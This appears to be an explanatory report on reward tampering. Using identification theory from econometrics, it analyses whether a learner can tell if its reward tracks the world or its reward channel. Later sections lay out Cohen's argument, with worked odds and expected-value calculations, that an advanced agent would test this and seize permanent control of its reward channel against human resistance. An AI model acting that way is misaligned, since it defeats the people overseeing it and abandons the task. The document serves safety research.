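# When Rival Hypotheses About a Learner's Reward Source Are Observationally Equivalent

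## The learner, its reward channel and the two hypotheses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns what to do from a numerical signal called the reward. The agent acts on its environment, receives observations and rewards, and tries to choose the actions that will bring it the most reward over the long run. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* traces this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a population of patients to cure as many as possible. In Thompson's problem, an action is the choice of a treatment, and the reward is a cured patient.

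Thompson's reward is what the doctor wants. An engineer can seldom arrange this, so the program instead receives a number from a sensor, a scoring routine or a person's rating, which the engineer intends as a sign that something worthwhile has happened. The reward channel is the physical and computational path this number takes. A learner that models where its rewards come from can suppose that reward depends on the worthwhile thing or that it depends on what the channel carries. While the channel is working properly, both hypotheses lead to the same predictions, and more experience of the same kind will not decide between them.

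Econometricians have a theory for cases like this, called the theory of identification. It covers which data and assumptions would single out one explanation among several that fit, and when nothing would. They developed it for economic variables such as prices and wages, but it extends naturally to the source of a learner's reward because its theorems are about equations and probability distributions, whatever the variables stand for.

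### A box, a camera and a number

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* proposes a definition of machine intelligence in which the agent's goal is, in a sense, always to collect reward. Environments differ in what produces the reward, and an agent has to find this out to do well. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in which an agent could reach either of two conclusions about what produces its reward. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, he imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be.

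The magic box reports the state of the world correctly by stipulation. Any real report might be flawed, and Cohen sets that problem aside to isolate another. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls the two problems reward hacking and wireheading. In the reward hacking that developers commonly see today, the reward function measures what they built it to measure, but that quantity captures the real objective badly. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A magic box rules out a badly chosen quantity, but the agent can still interfere with the measurement.

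Cohen points a camera at the box, runs a program that turns the image of the digits into a number, and gives the agent that number as its reward. When an interviewer asks why nobody simply tells the agent to make the world better, Cohen answers that an agent has actions and observations, and that he has seen no convincing proposal for where a sentence of instructions would enter the procedure that picks the actions, though he does not think it impossible. Language models now act on written instructions, but developers train them to do so partly with rewards, which arrive through a separate channel. Replacing the box with economic statistics sent over the internet would not remove the need for a physical system to carry the number from the world to the agent.

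Write W for the number on the box (the world), M for the number the camera picks up (the message) and R for the reward. Cohen offers two hypotheses that explain the agent's past equally well:

- The distal hypothesis is R = W. Reward depends on the state of the world that the designer cares about.
- The proximal hypothesis is R = M. Reward depends on what the reward channel carries, whatever the state of the world.

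Here, "proximal" means near the agent's computation and "distal" means far from it. Cohen took the words from the problem of distal content, a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about why a perception is about a distant tree rather than the light that reaches the eye.

Some invented readings show how the hypotheses fare.

| Situation | W | M | R | Error of R = W | Error of R = M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
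| Clear view | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear view | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear view | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Card reading 1.00 before the camera | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 |

When the view is clear, M equals W, so the two hypotheses assign the same probability to every reward. A learner that updates by Bayes's rule multiplies its odds on the hypotheses by the ratio of these probabilities, which is always 1. If it began at three to one in favour of the distal hypothesis, it is still at three to one after a million rewards. Random noise in the reward would not change this, as long as W and M agree.

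The two hypotheses can be distinguished only when W and M differ. Cohen creates such a case by putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The camera reads the number on the paper, and the program passes it to the agent's algorithm, which treats it as reward like any other. To notice that R now differs from W, the learner needs some knowledge of W that does not come through the blocked camera. It could get this from a second view of the box, or from a model of the world good enough to infer what the box is showing.

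### The example as a causal diagram

Read as algebra, the example is puzzling. If M = W and R = M, then R = W follows, so during all the clear-view period both hypotheses are true statements about the numbers. They disagree about mechanism. *A structural causal framework for interventions on evolutionary accumulation models*, a paper on modelling in biology, spells out the convention that makes such a disagreement expressible. In a structural causal model each equation stands for a mechanism that assigns a value to the variable on its left-hand side, and nobody may turn it round or substitute into it as one would in algebra. With ":=" for "gets its value from", and a clear view, the two hypotheses come out differently:

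- Distal: M := W and R := W.
- Proximal: M := W and R := M.

A causal diagram represents such equations graphically, with an arrow from X to Y exactly when X appears in the equation for Y (*Causal Models*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The proximal hypothesis is a chain, W → M → R. The distal hypothesis is a fork, M ← W → R, in which the camera does not affect the reward.

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding its usual causes while leaving every other mechanism alone. The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter control the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it has intervened on the flame. This changes how the meat cooks but not the gas level. On the diagram, the intervention removes the arrows into the flame and keeps the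 arrow from the flame to the meat. The usual notation for setting X to x is do(X = x).

Cohen's card is an intervention on M. It removes the arrow from W to M, so the two hypotheses can give different rewards. Under do(M = 1), the proximal hypothesis gives R = 1 and the distal hypothesis gives R = W, which was 0.40 in the table. An intervention on W can't distinguish them. If the agent improves the world and the number on the box rises to 0.90, the camera's reading and the reward rise with it under either hypothesis. Repeating such improvements wouldn't help the agent learn whether its reward depends on W or M.

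Seeing that M is 1 is also different from making it 1. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, a survey, describes conditioning on a value as passively observing it, and the do-operation as imposing the value whatever the variable's original state. In the box example, when the view is clear, a camera reading of 1 means the box also reads 1, so P(R = 1 | M = 1) is 1 on both hypotheses. But P(R = 1 | do(M = 1)) is 1 on the proximal hypothesis and P(W = 1) on the distal one, and the chance that the world is as good as it could possibly be is presumably small.

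The computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop the modern form of these models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, he acknowledges that econometricians have read causal equations this way, as claims about the outcomes of hypothetical experiments, since at least Haavelmo in 1944.

The diagram also shows that the proximal hypothesis is one of a family, because whether an arrow is direct depends on which variables the modeller includes. If we add C, the number sent down the wire after the program reads the image, the chain becomes W → M → C → R, and M is now an indirect cause. Cohen mentions this variant and, later in the interview, another in which reward is about the value in a certain memory cell. The card cannot distinguish R = M from R = C because it changes M and C together. Distinguishing them would require changing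 the number on the wire directly.

### What the reward depends on and what the designer meant

Asking what a reward is about can mean asking what the received reward in fact depends on (the cause question) or what the designer meant it to indicate (the intention question). In Cohen's example the answers differ. The reward depends on M, because the engineer connected the equipment that way, but the engineer meant it to indicate W. The engineer, unlike the learner, knows both answers without doing any experiment.

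The card helps answer the cause question. After a reward of 1.00 with the box at 0.40, the learner can rule out R = W as an account of what drives its reward. It cannot conclude from this alone that the designer wanted high camera readings. Suppose two designers have identical boxes, cameras and programs, but one wants the world to go well and the other is a camera tester who only wants large numbers in the frame. W, M and R take the same values in both laboratories, with or without the card, so a learner could not work out which laboratory it was in from any record of those three variables.

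Reasoning about intention requires a further variable in the model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) includes one, a true reward function r* that represents the designer's preferences by giving every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The agent does not know r*, so the paper treats it as random, and the agent optimises a proxy, a second function that approximates r*. One way to obtain a proxy is to infer a reward function from the designer's choices between pairs of partial histories, using a model of how the designer chooses. These choices can be informative about r* because the choice model makes them depend on it. Nothing in the card experiment depends on r* in that way.

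If the designer runs in and pulls the card away, however, that action is evidence about the designer's intention, at least for a learner with some view of why people pull cards away from cameras. The reward of 1.00 that arrived in the meantime adds nothing to that evidence.

Which question matters to a learner depends on what it is designed to do. For a program that maximises R, only the cause question matters. Even if it learned that the designer meant W, it would still maximise R by controlling M. The intention question matters only if the learner's task is to pursue what the designer meant.

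### From the delusion box to the 2022 paper

The standard formalism of reinforcement learning rules out interference with the reward channel by definition. It treats the computation of reward as part of the environment, which the agent cannot alter at will, because the reward defines the task. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) drops this assumption. It places a "delusion box" between the agent and the environment proper. The box is a function that turns the observation the environment sends into the observation the agent receives, and the agent can reprogram it as part of each action. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, which corresponds to the clear view in Cohen's example, and reprogramming it has the same effect as the card.

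Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of idealised agent would use the delusion box. A reinforcement learner would use it if it were confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. The maximum reward is 1, so using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P), because the agent can get at most 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore prefers to use the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r), and may prefer to at lower values of P. If r is one half, 1/(2 − r) is two thirds.

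Two other agents in the paper also use the box. One has a goal defined over its observations and fabricates the shortest string of observations that satisfies that goal. The other tries to predict its inputs correctly, so it feeds itself a predictable sequence. An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment does not use the box, because fabricated inputs would keep it from learning more about that environment. Ring and Orseau present most of these claims as "statements" with supporting "arguments" rather than as theorems.

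Their reinforcement learner's utility is defined as the reward that comes out of the box, so the proximal reading is built in and the agent only has to learn whether a box exists. Daniel Dewey, also in 2011, argued that reward maximisation does not match human goals. He proposed "value learners" instead, agents that start out uncertain which utility function to maximise and learn about it as they go. A value learner can work on the intention question, but only if its designers specify what counts as evidence about the unknown function, and they cannot get that specification from the data.

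Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, describes a case with the same structure as the box and the camera but with many hidden variables. The agent's designers intend putting a real apricot on a plate to be the only effective way for it to get the reward input, but a sufficiently capable agent would have others. The entry sketches an untested toy problem in which the environment consists of hidden variables and the agent's primary input is a complicated function of them, playing the role of the video camera.

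Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) give the fullest statement of the problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They find that an idealised agent which learns its goal from observations "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The agent may conclude that "what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself", and "no observation can refute that". This is consistent with the interview, where Cohen expects the card to falsify the distal hypothesis, because the card refutes R = W only as an answer to the cause question. A claim about what satisfied the designers answers the intention question, which the card does not test.

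The hypotheses also differ in how easily they can be refuted on the question of what causes the reward. A single card can refute the distal hypothesis. A fault in the wire can refute a particular proximal hypothesis by making R differ from M, but the learner can then move one step inward, to C, and from there to the memory cell. The last step is R = R, which no experiment could contradict and which contains no information about the world. Cohen and colleagues argue that, under several further assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would run the test and then take control of its own reward.

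## What observational equivalence means and when it cannot be broken

After a million clear-view rewards, the learner with the box and the camera still had its original odds on the two hypotheses. Economists had the same problem when they tried to estimate demand curves from market records. In 1915 Philip Wright pointed out that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which sloped upwards, was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand (described in *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel's 2018 survey of the field). The theory that grew out of such cases starts by defining when two explanations fit the data equally well.

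### Structures and the data they generate

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, note that an investigator often wants to know the mechanism behind the observed variables as well as their distribution. They call a full account of the mechanism a structure. It consists of a probability distribution for the latent (unobserved) variables and a set of equations that determine the observed variables from the latent ones. A structure generates exactly one distribution of observed data, but several structures may generate the same distribution, in which case they are observationally equivalent.

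The investigator also has to decide which structures are possible. Econometricians call this set a model, but that word has other uses in machine learning, so this report calls it a class of structures. A quantity's identified set contains every value it takes in the structures in the class that are equivalent to the true one. If the set has only one member, the quantity is identified, meaning that the data determine its value. If the set contains every value the class allows, the data do not narrow it down.

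These definitions assume that the investigator knows the exact distribution of the observed variables, which Koopmans and Reiersol describe as a limit that very large samples approach but never reach. A larger sample therefore cannot settle a question that is still open at that limit. The dictionary entry *identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) gives the example of a normally distributed variable whose mean is the difference between two unknown numbers. If the mean is 3, more observations will estimate it more precisely, but they cannot show whether the two numbers are, say, 5 and 2 or 103 and 100.

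None of these economists wrote about reward channels, but applying their definitions to one is a small extension of their work, because the definitions need only a record with a probability distribution. With a clear view, the distal and proximal hypotheses imply the same distribution of W, M and R, so they are observationally equivalent.

### Why prices and quantities do not reveal a demand curve

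The standard example of a failure of identification is a market for a single good, which Koopmans (1949) analyses in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*. Buyers want less as the price rises, sellers offer more, and the recorded price p and quantity q are those at which the two schedules cross. Suppose both schedules are straight lines with constant slopes, and that unobserved disturbances u and v, each averaging zero, shift them from one period to the next. With invented numbers:

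- Demand: q = 10 − p + u
- Supply: q = 2 + p + v

Without disturbances, the lines cross at a price of 4 and a quantity of 6. Disturbances scatter the recorded points around that crossing. Each point lies on both the demand line and the supply line for its period, so a line fitted through all the points need not be a demand line or a supply line.

Koopmans imagines a prankster who knows the true equations and mixes them. Two thirds of the demand equation plus one third of the supply equation gives the prankster's "demand", and two fifths of demand plus three fifths of supply gives the prankster's "supply":

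- False demand: q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3
- False supply: q = 26/5 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5

The false supply and demand lines both slope in the expected directions. Each is a weighted sum of the two true equations, so any price and quantity that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false ones. The false structure therefore fits every record that the true one fits, and Koopmans concludes that no number of observations would show that it is false.

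The two structures imply different outcomes if a government taxes sellers 2 per unit. The quantity falls from 6 to 5 in the true structure, but only to 5.75 in the false one. Without the tax, their forecasts are identical. Koopmans concludes more generally that knowing the distribution of the data is enough for prediction as long as the structure doesn't change. To predict the effect of a policy that changes the structure, the old data must identify the structural quantities that the prediction requires.

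Extra knowledge can expose the prankster. Suppose rainfall affects the harvest but not what buyers want, and a wet season adds 2 to supply. The lines then cross, on average, at a price of 3 and a quantity of 7. Rain does not move demand, so (4, 6) and (3, 7) both lie on the average demand line, and its slope must be −1. The prankster's false demand equation would now contain rainfall, which the class of structures forbids. The supply equation still cannot be identified, because rainfall is allowed to appear in it and a mixture of the two equations therefore still has a permitted form. Rainfall also helps only if it actually affects supply. Koopmans mentions that knowing u and v are independent could expose the prankster too, since the mixed disturbances might not be independent.

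### The same problem in a reward equation

Cohen's two hypotheses are the extreme cases of one equation, R = aW + bM. The distal hypothesis is (a, b) = (1, 0), the proximal hypothesis is (0, 1), and (0.5, 0.5) makes the reward depend equally on the world (W) and the message (M). The econometric results cited below apply to this equation, although they were not proved with rewards in mind.

If M always equals W, the equation reduces to R = (a + b)W. The learner sees that R equals W and concludes that a + b = 1. Every pair (a, b) on that line is observationally equivalent to every other. Lewbel lists this problem, perfect collinearity, among six common reasons why identification fails. Dufour and Hsiao give the condition for deciding which combinations of coefficients can still be identified. Here, only a + b and its multiples can be, so the learner cannot identify the difference a − b, which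 would separate the world from the message.

| (a, b) | Reward with a clear view, W = M = 0.40 | Reward with a card, W = 0.40, M = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| (0, 1) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

With the card in place, the reward is 0.4a + b. Since a + b = 1, one noiseless reading of the reward determines both a and b. For example, a reward of 0.70 means a = b = 0.5.

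It isn't enough for M and W to differ. If the camera always reported half the number on the box, M would never equal W (unless both were zero), yet the data would fix only a + b/2. M has to vary in a way that W does not account for. A theorem from Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, makes this exact. Under weak regularity conditions, parameters are locally identified, meaning distinguishable from all nearby values, if and only if the information matrix is nonsingular. This matrix measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the parameters. Suppose the reward contains normal noise with known variance σ², unrelated to W and M, and write D for the discrepancy M − W. The determinant of the matrix for a and b is then

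(E[W²] E[D²] − E[WD]²) / σ⁴,

where E denotes an average. It is zero if D is always zero, or if D is always the same multiple of W, as with the halving camera. Otherwise it is positive, provided W is not always zero. A card in one reading out of a thousand is therefore enough for identification, although the learner might need a great many readings to estimate a and b accurately.

A Bayesian learner can always compute a posterior, even when its data cannot identify a and b separately. Suppose its initial beliefs about a and b are independent normal distributions with mean 0.5 and variance 1. It learns from clear-view data that a + b = 1, which reduces its variance for a from 1 to 0.5, and more clear-view data cannot reduce it further. The prior alone determines how the learner spreads its belief along the line a + b = 1.

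Equivalence therefore depends on the data regime, meaning which variables the learner sees and whether it passively observes, randomises or sets them. Lewbel's definition of identification includes this dependence, because it starts from what would be knowable given unlimited data of the kind at hand. If the learner sees W, adding cards to the regime separates pairs that were equivalent without them. But suppose the learner records only M and R, and the reward follows the camera. R then equals M every time, with or without a card. A distal structure would generate the same record if the box happened to show the same number as each card.

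It is reasonable to call that coincidence absurd, but doing so restricts the class of structures, and equivalence also depends on the class. A class broader than the linear one would allow any reward of the form W + g(D) with g(0) = 0. A card that makes D equal to 0.6 would then reveal g(0.6) but not the rest of g. A learner that instead narrowed the class by assuming b = 0 would find a = 1 from clear-view data alone, but it would have learned nothing about the camera from the data. Koopmans and Reiersol warn that an investigator should choose the class from prior knowledge of the subject, and perhaps for simplicity, but never because it makes an interesting quantity identifiable.

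They also point out that the data can sometimes reveal whether a quantity is identified. A learner that sees both W and M can notice that they have never differed and infer that it can't yet identify a and b. It would then know what sort of experiment to look for.

### Corrupted rewards and their reversed twins

Researchers in reinforcement learning can vary an agent's actions and generate millions of trajectories, whereas econometricians usually have to take their data as they find them, as Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that even a learner with this freedom cannot settle every question about its reward.

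Their setting is a corrupt reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two:

- The true reward R\*(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that represents what the designers want in state s.
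- The corruption function C turns the true reward into the observed one, possibly by a different rule in each state, so that R(s) = C_s(R\*(s)).

The learner sees the state and the observed reward R(s), but never the true reward R\*(s). In one of the paper's examples, a household robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged wherever the sensor works.

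This learner is better placed than the one with the camera because it can see the full state. By visiting every state, it can find out what the observed reward depends on, which answers the cause question. The theorem concerns the intention question, which is how much the designers value each state.

The theorem measures failure by regret, the true reward a policy is expected to lose over t steps in an environment compared with the best policy for that environment. A policy is any rule, possibly random, for choosing actions based on the record so far, so policies include every programme of experiments the learner could carry out. A policy's worst-case regret is its largest regret in any environment in the class. Suppose the possible rewards are equally spaced from 0 to 1, and the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Then every policy has a worst-case regret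 at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a reversed twin. The twin has the same states, actions and transition rule. Its true reward is 1 − R\*(s), and its corruption function, C′, undoes the reversal before applying the original corruption: C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Both belong to the class, since the class contains all such functions. The observed reward in the twin is

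C′_s(1 − R\*(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R\*(s))) = C_s(R\*(s)) = R(s),

the same as in the original.

Every policy therefore produces the same records with the same probabilities in both environments. If this holds for records up to some step, it also holds for the next step, because the policy picks its action from the record alone, the transition rule is the same, and the new state brings the same observed reward. Everitt and colleagues write that the twins have the same distribution over histories, which is true if histories consist of states, actions and observed rewards. Their formal definition also includes the true rewards, which differ between the twins, but the proof does not depend on those matching.

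The rest is arithmetic. In any state the two true rewards add up to 1, and a policy visits the states with the same probabilities in both environments. If the policy expects a total true reward of G in the original, it therefore expects t − G in the twin. Let B be the highest total that any policy can expect in the original and L the lowest. The highest total in the twin is then t − L, and the policy's regrets are

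- in the original: B − G
- in the twin: (t − L) − (t − G) = G − L.

These add up to B − L whatever the policy does, so one of them must be at least (B − L)/2. B − L is also the regret of the worst possible policy in the original environment. Choosing the original environment to make B − L as large as possible completes the proof.

In econometric terms, which Everitt and colleagues do not use, the twins are observationally equivalent under every policy. The true reward is even less constrained than the twins suggest. The class includes corruption functions that ignore the true reward and return a fixed reading in each state, so any true reward function is compatible with any observed one. The identified set for R\* is therefore the whole class. The twins matter because policies that are good in one environment are bad in the other, so an agent that cannot tell them apart is guaranteed a loss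 in at least one.

### The shower and the cake

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a robot that could stand in the shower or bake cakes. A simplified version with only two states, where the robot can choose either state at every step, shows where the one-half in the theorem comes from.

| | Shower | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward, in both environments | 1 | 0 |
| True reward if the sensor is accurate | 1 | 0 |
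| True reward in the reversed twin | 0 | 1 |

Let f be the fraction of time the robot expects to spend in the shower. If the sensor is accurate, the best policy earns 1 per step and the robot earns f, so its regret is 1 − f per step. In the twin, its regret is f per step. These two regrets sum to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

A robot that always stands in the shower has a worst-case regret of 1 per step, and so does one that always bakes. Tossing a coin at every step achieves the minimum worst-case regret, one half per step. Investigating first doesn't help. A robot that tries both rooms a thousand times before committing to one observes the same rewards in either environment, so it commits to the shower with the same probability in both.

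The theorem is about the worst case, and a robot with prior beliefs may expect to do much better. If it gives nine to one odds that the sensor is accurate, it expects to lose only 0.1 per step by standing in the shower. That may be a sensible bet, but the robot's confidence comes entirely from its prior beliefs, and the odds will still be nine to one after any number of showers and cakes.

### Three kinds of equivalence

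Any intervention that moves M separately from W, such as putting a card in front of the camera, breaks the equivalence of the distal and proximal hypotheses, provided the learner can still see W.

No intervention can distinguish the reversed twins, because the proof covers every policy. Distinguishing them requires either evidence about the true reward from outside this record or a link assumption, which ties observed rewards to the intended goal and cannot be tested with the reward data alone. The simplest link assumption is that no rewards are corrupted. Koopmans and Reiersol call a restriction observationally restrictive if it rules out some distribution of the data that the wider class allows, and only such restrictions can be tested. The assumption of no corruption is not restrictive in this sense, since any pattern of observed rewards could be a pattern of true ones. The data also cannot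 refute the assumption that every reward is reversed.

Some equivalences are harmless because the best choice is the same under every rival hypothesis. Suppose the robot cannot tell whether the true rewards for shower and cake are 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.2. The shower is the best choice either way, though by a different margin. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains a well-known case in reward learning, in which an expert's behaviour determines a reward function only up to a state-dependent shaping term.

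Lazzati and Metelli (2025) give a way to measure the harm in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They study the set of rewards that are equally compatible with some feedback, such as demonstrations or comparisons. Each decision has a worst-case loss, which is the loss if the least favourable reward in the set is the true one. They call the smallest worst-case loss over all available decisions the uninformativeness of the feedback for that use. The robot is not one of their examples, but applying the measure to it gives one half per step for the reversed twins and zero for the choice between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.2).

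The reversed twin environments are a problem only for a learner that is trying to earn the true reward. A program that maximises observed reward stands in the shower in both, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

The measure also depends on which actions are available. If nothing the camera learner can do would make M differ from W, it can predict its rewards knowing only that a + b = 1, and improving the world is the best policy under both hypotheses. Once it can reach a piece of card, the best policy is to hold up a 1 under the proximal hypothesis, but still to improve the world under the distal one. The tax had the same effect in the market example, where two structures that implied the same untaxed prices and quantities led to different predictions about a new policy. An equivalence that was harmless during training could therefore start to matter when the learner acquires a new ability,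 with no change in the reward data it was trained on.

### Is unrestricted corruption a fair assumption?

One objection is that the theorem unrealistically allows every conceivable corruption function, even though an engineer who has built a reward channel knows something about how it fails. On this view, the theorem shows only that a learner can't conclude anything from its sensor if it has been told nothing about how the sensor behaves.

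Everitt and colleagues largely agree. They call the result unsurprising because, when the class includes every corruption function, there is effectively no connection between observed and true reward. They conclude that researchers should state precisely "in which way the observed reward is related to the true reward".

That reply is sound, and the proof supports a somewhat stronger one, because it uses only one environment and its twin. A class containing only the accurate sensor and the fully reversed one gives the robot the same minimum regret of one half per step. Shrinking the class therefore doesn't help unless it rules out one twin and keeps the other, and doing so requires knowledge of the sensor or the designers that the rewards do not supply.

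Everitt and colleagues propose assuming that at most q states are corrupt, and that these do not include any states that the designers have made safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory. Suppose neither room is safe and q is 1. The reversed twin is ruled out because it requires both readings to be wrong. Three possibilities for the true rewards of shower and cake remain: (1, 0) if both readings are right, (0, 0) if the shower reading is wrong, and (1, 1) if the cake reading is wrong. The true reward is still not identified, but this fairly weak link assumption has made the equivalence harmless, because the shower is at least as good as the cake in all three cases and the robot can stand there without regret.

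The general case is harder than the example. Everitt and colleagues construct classes of environments in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can move to any state in one step, and high true rewards are plentiful. Two idealised Bayesian agents, one maximising observed reward and the other maximising expected true reward, still do almost as badly as possible. With n states at risk of corruption, their worst-case long-run regret is 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 with ten such states. Whichever state the agent settles on after seeing every reading, the class contains an environment with the same readings in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. Only two readings need to be corrupt for this to happen. For the agent that maximises expected true reward, the result requires a prior that leads it to prefer one state over all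 the others, which nearly all priors do. Everitt and colleagues get better results by also changing the data, letting the agent observe a state's reward from several other states.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) makes a different link assumption. It assumes that true reward is smooth, meaning that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, and that corruption is "spiky", meaning that corrupt states violate this limit more than any other state does. Its algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the limit, then marks them as corrupt in that order until the next state is consistent with all those left unmarked.

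They tested it on a small grid in which true reward rises towards a goal and a few cells display 11 when their true reward is 6. A standard learning algorithm trained on the displayed rewards went to a corrupt cell and earned an average true reward of 48, against 64 for the same algorithm trained on the true rewards. With corruption detection added, the algorithm also reached 64 using only the displayed rewards, though it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes as the one trained on the true rewards. On a second grid, where the best route runs through corrupt cells, it again reached 64, with about 2.1 times as many episodes.

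Smoothness alone would not rule out the reversed twin, because reversing a smooth reward leaves it equally smooth. The spikiness requirement rules it out because corrupt states must stand out from their neighbours. If a sensor fault did reverse the reward in every cell of an otherwise uncorrupted grid, the displayed rewards would still be smooth, and the algorithm would mark no cell as corrupt.

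## What the learner's own experiments can show

A learner that can act in the room doesn't need anyone else to hold a card in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced one to run the experiment itself and then take control of the camera. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen breaks the argument into six assumptions, which amount to the following:

1. The learner forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
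2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information when the information is worth having.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal hypothesis as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of the reward channel.
6. It can beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, in any contest that it is possible to win.

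If the first four assumptions hold, the learner runs the test and adopts the proximal hypothesis. If the last two also hold, it then takes permanent control of the channel. Cohen says the argument pushes uncertainty about the future into its assumptions, and he encourages researchers to design agents that violate at least one of them.

In support of the first assumption, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use the first few plays of each game to guess what earns reward and test its guesses. A program could perform well on a narrow task without this reasoning, so the assumption covers only learners that must work out their goal as they act. Whether trained networks hold such hypotheses is an empirical question, and Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that they do for one family of training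 methods. Cohen does not regard rational planning as inevitable either, since he has designed an agent that lacks it, but he expects ordinary progress to produce agents that have it.

### Why only the distal hypothesis is at risk

The learner can tell the hypotheses apart by changing the card while the box stays the same, or by leaving the card in place while the box changes.

| Experiment | Reward if R = W | Reward if R = M |
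|---|---|---|
| Box stays at 0.40, card changes from 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.40 throughout | 0.20, then 0.90 |
| Card stays at 0.70, box rises from 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40, then 0.60 | 0.70 throughout |

In Cohen's laboratory, the prediction in the last column is correct both times. The same would be true in any laboratory if M stood for everything the channel delivers. To refute R = M, the learner would have to receive a reward that differed from what the channel delivered. This is impossible because the reward channel is by definition the path by which rewards reach the learner.

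A learner that knew enough about computers could therefore predict the result of the experiment. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, make a similar point about AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. One of these hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Since that hypothesis is true, they expect it to dominate the agent's beliefs eventually. A learner that understood its own machinery this well could reach the proximal hypothesis without holding up a card, so the argument would not need to assume that testing requires it to give up little.

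### How quickly the odds change

Suppose a less knowledgeable learner starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal hypothesis. Its equipment is slightly noisy, so in 1% of the trials that separate the hypotheses, it receives the reward that the false one predicts. Clear-view rewards still leave the odds unchanged. With a card in place, a reward that matches the card has a probability of 0.01 under the distal hypothesis and 0.99 under the proximal one, so each such reward divides the odds by 99.

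| Evidence so far | Odds, distal to proximal |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 to 1 |
| A million clear-view rewards | 1,000 to 1 |
| One separating trial | about 10 to 1 |
| Two separating trials | about 0.1 to 1 |
| Three separating trials | about 0.001 to 1 |

The calculation assumes that faults occur independently. If a single fault could spoil two trials in a row, the second would count for less.

Even a learner that started at odds of a billion to one against the proximal hypothesis would favour it after five trials. A strong prior therefore delays the conclusion by only a few experiments, but it has a much larger effect on whether the learner experiments at all.

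### Whether a test is worth making

In an extreme example from Cohen, a learner thinks one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It should not bother to find out which is correct. A calculation with invented numbers shows when finding out becomes worthwhile.

Suppose that improving the world earns the learner 0.5 per step under either hypothesis. Controlling the camera would earn it 1 per step under the proximal hypothesis but nothing under the distal one, because it would be neglecting the world. The learner can run a test that definitively identifies the true hypothesis, but it forgoes 0.5 in reward from lost work. Let p be the probability that the proximal hypothesis is true, where p is at most one half, and let N be the number of rewards still to come after the test. If the test confirms the proximal hypothesis, the learner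 switches to controlling the camera and gains an extra 0.5 on each of the N rewards. The expected gain is 0.5 × p × N, so the test is worth running when N is greater than 1/p.

| Prior odds for the distal hypothesis | Test is worthwhile if more than this many rewards remain |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,001 |
| 1,000,000,000 to 1 | 1,000,000,001 |

In Cohen's example, with five rewards left, the expected gain from the test is 2.5 billionths of a unit of reward. But a learner that received one reward per second and expected to run for more than about 32 years would find the test worthwhile even at odds of a billion to one.

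With 1% noise, a single trial has no value to a learner that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the distal hypothesis, because that hypothesis would remain the better bet whatever the result. The learner therefore has to plan to run a second trial if the first points to the camera. Allowing for this second trial, and for the small chance that both trials mislead the learner, raises the threshold from 1,001 rewards to about 1,150.

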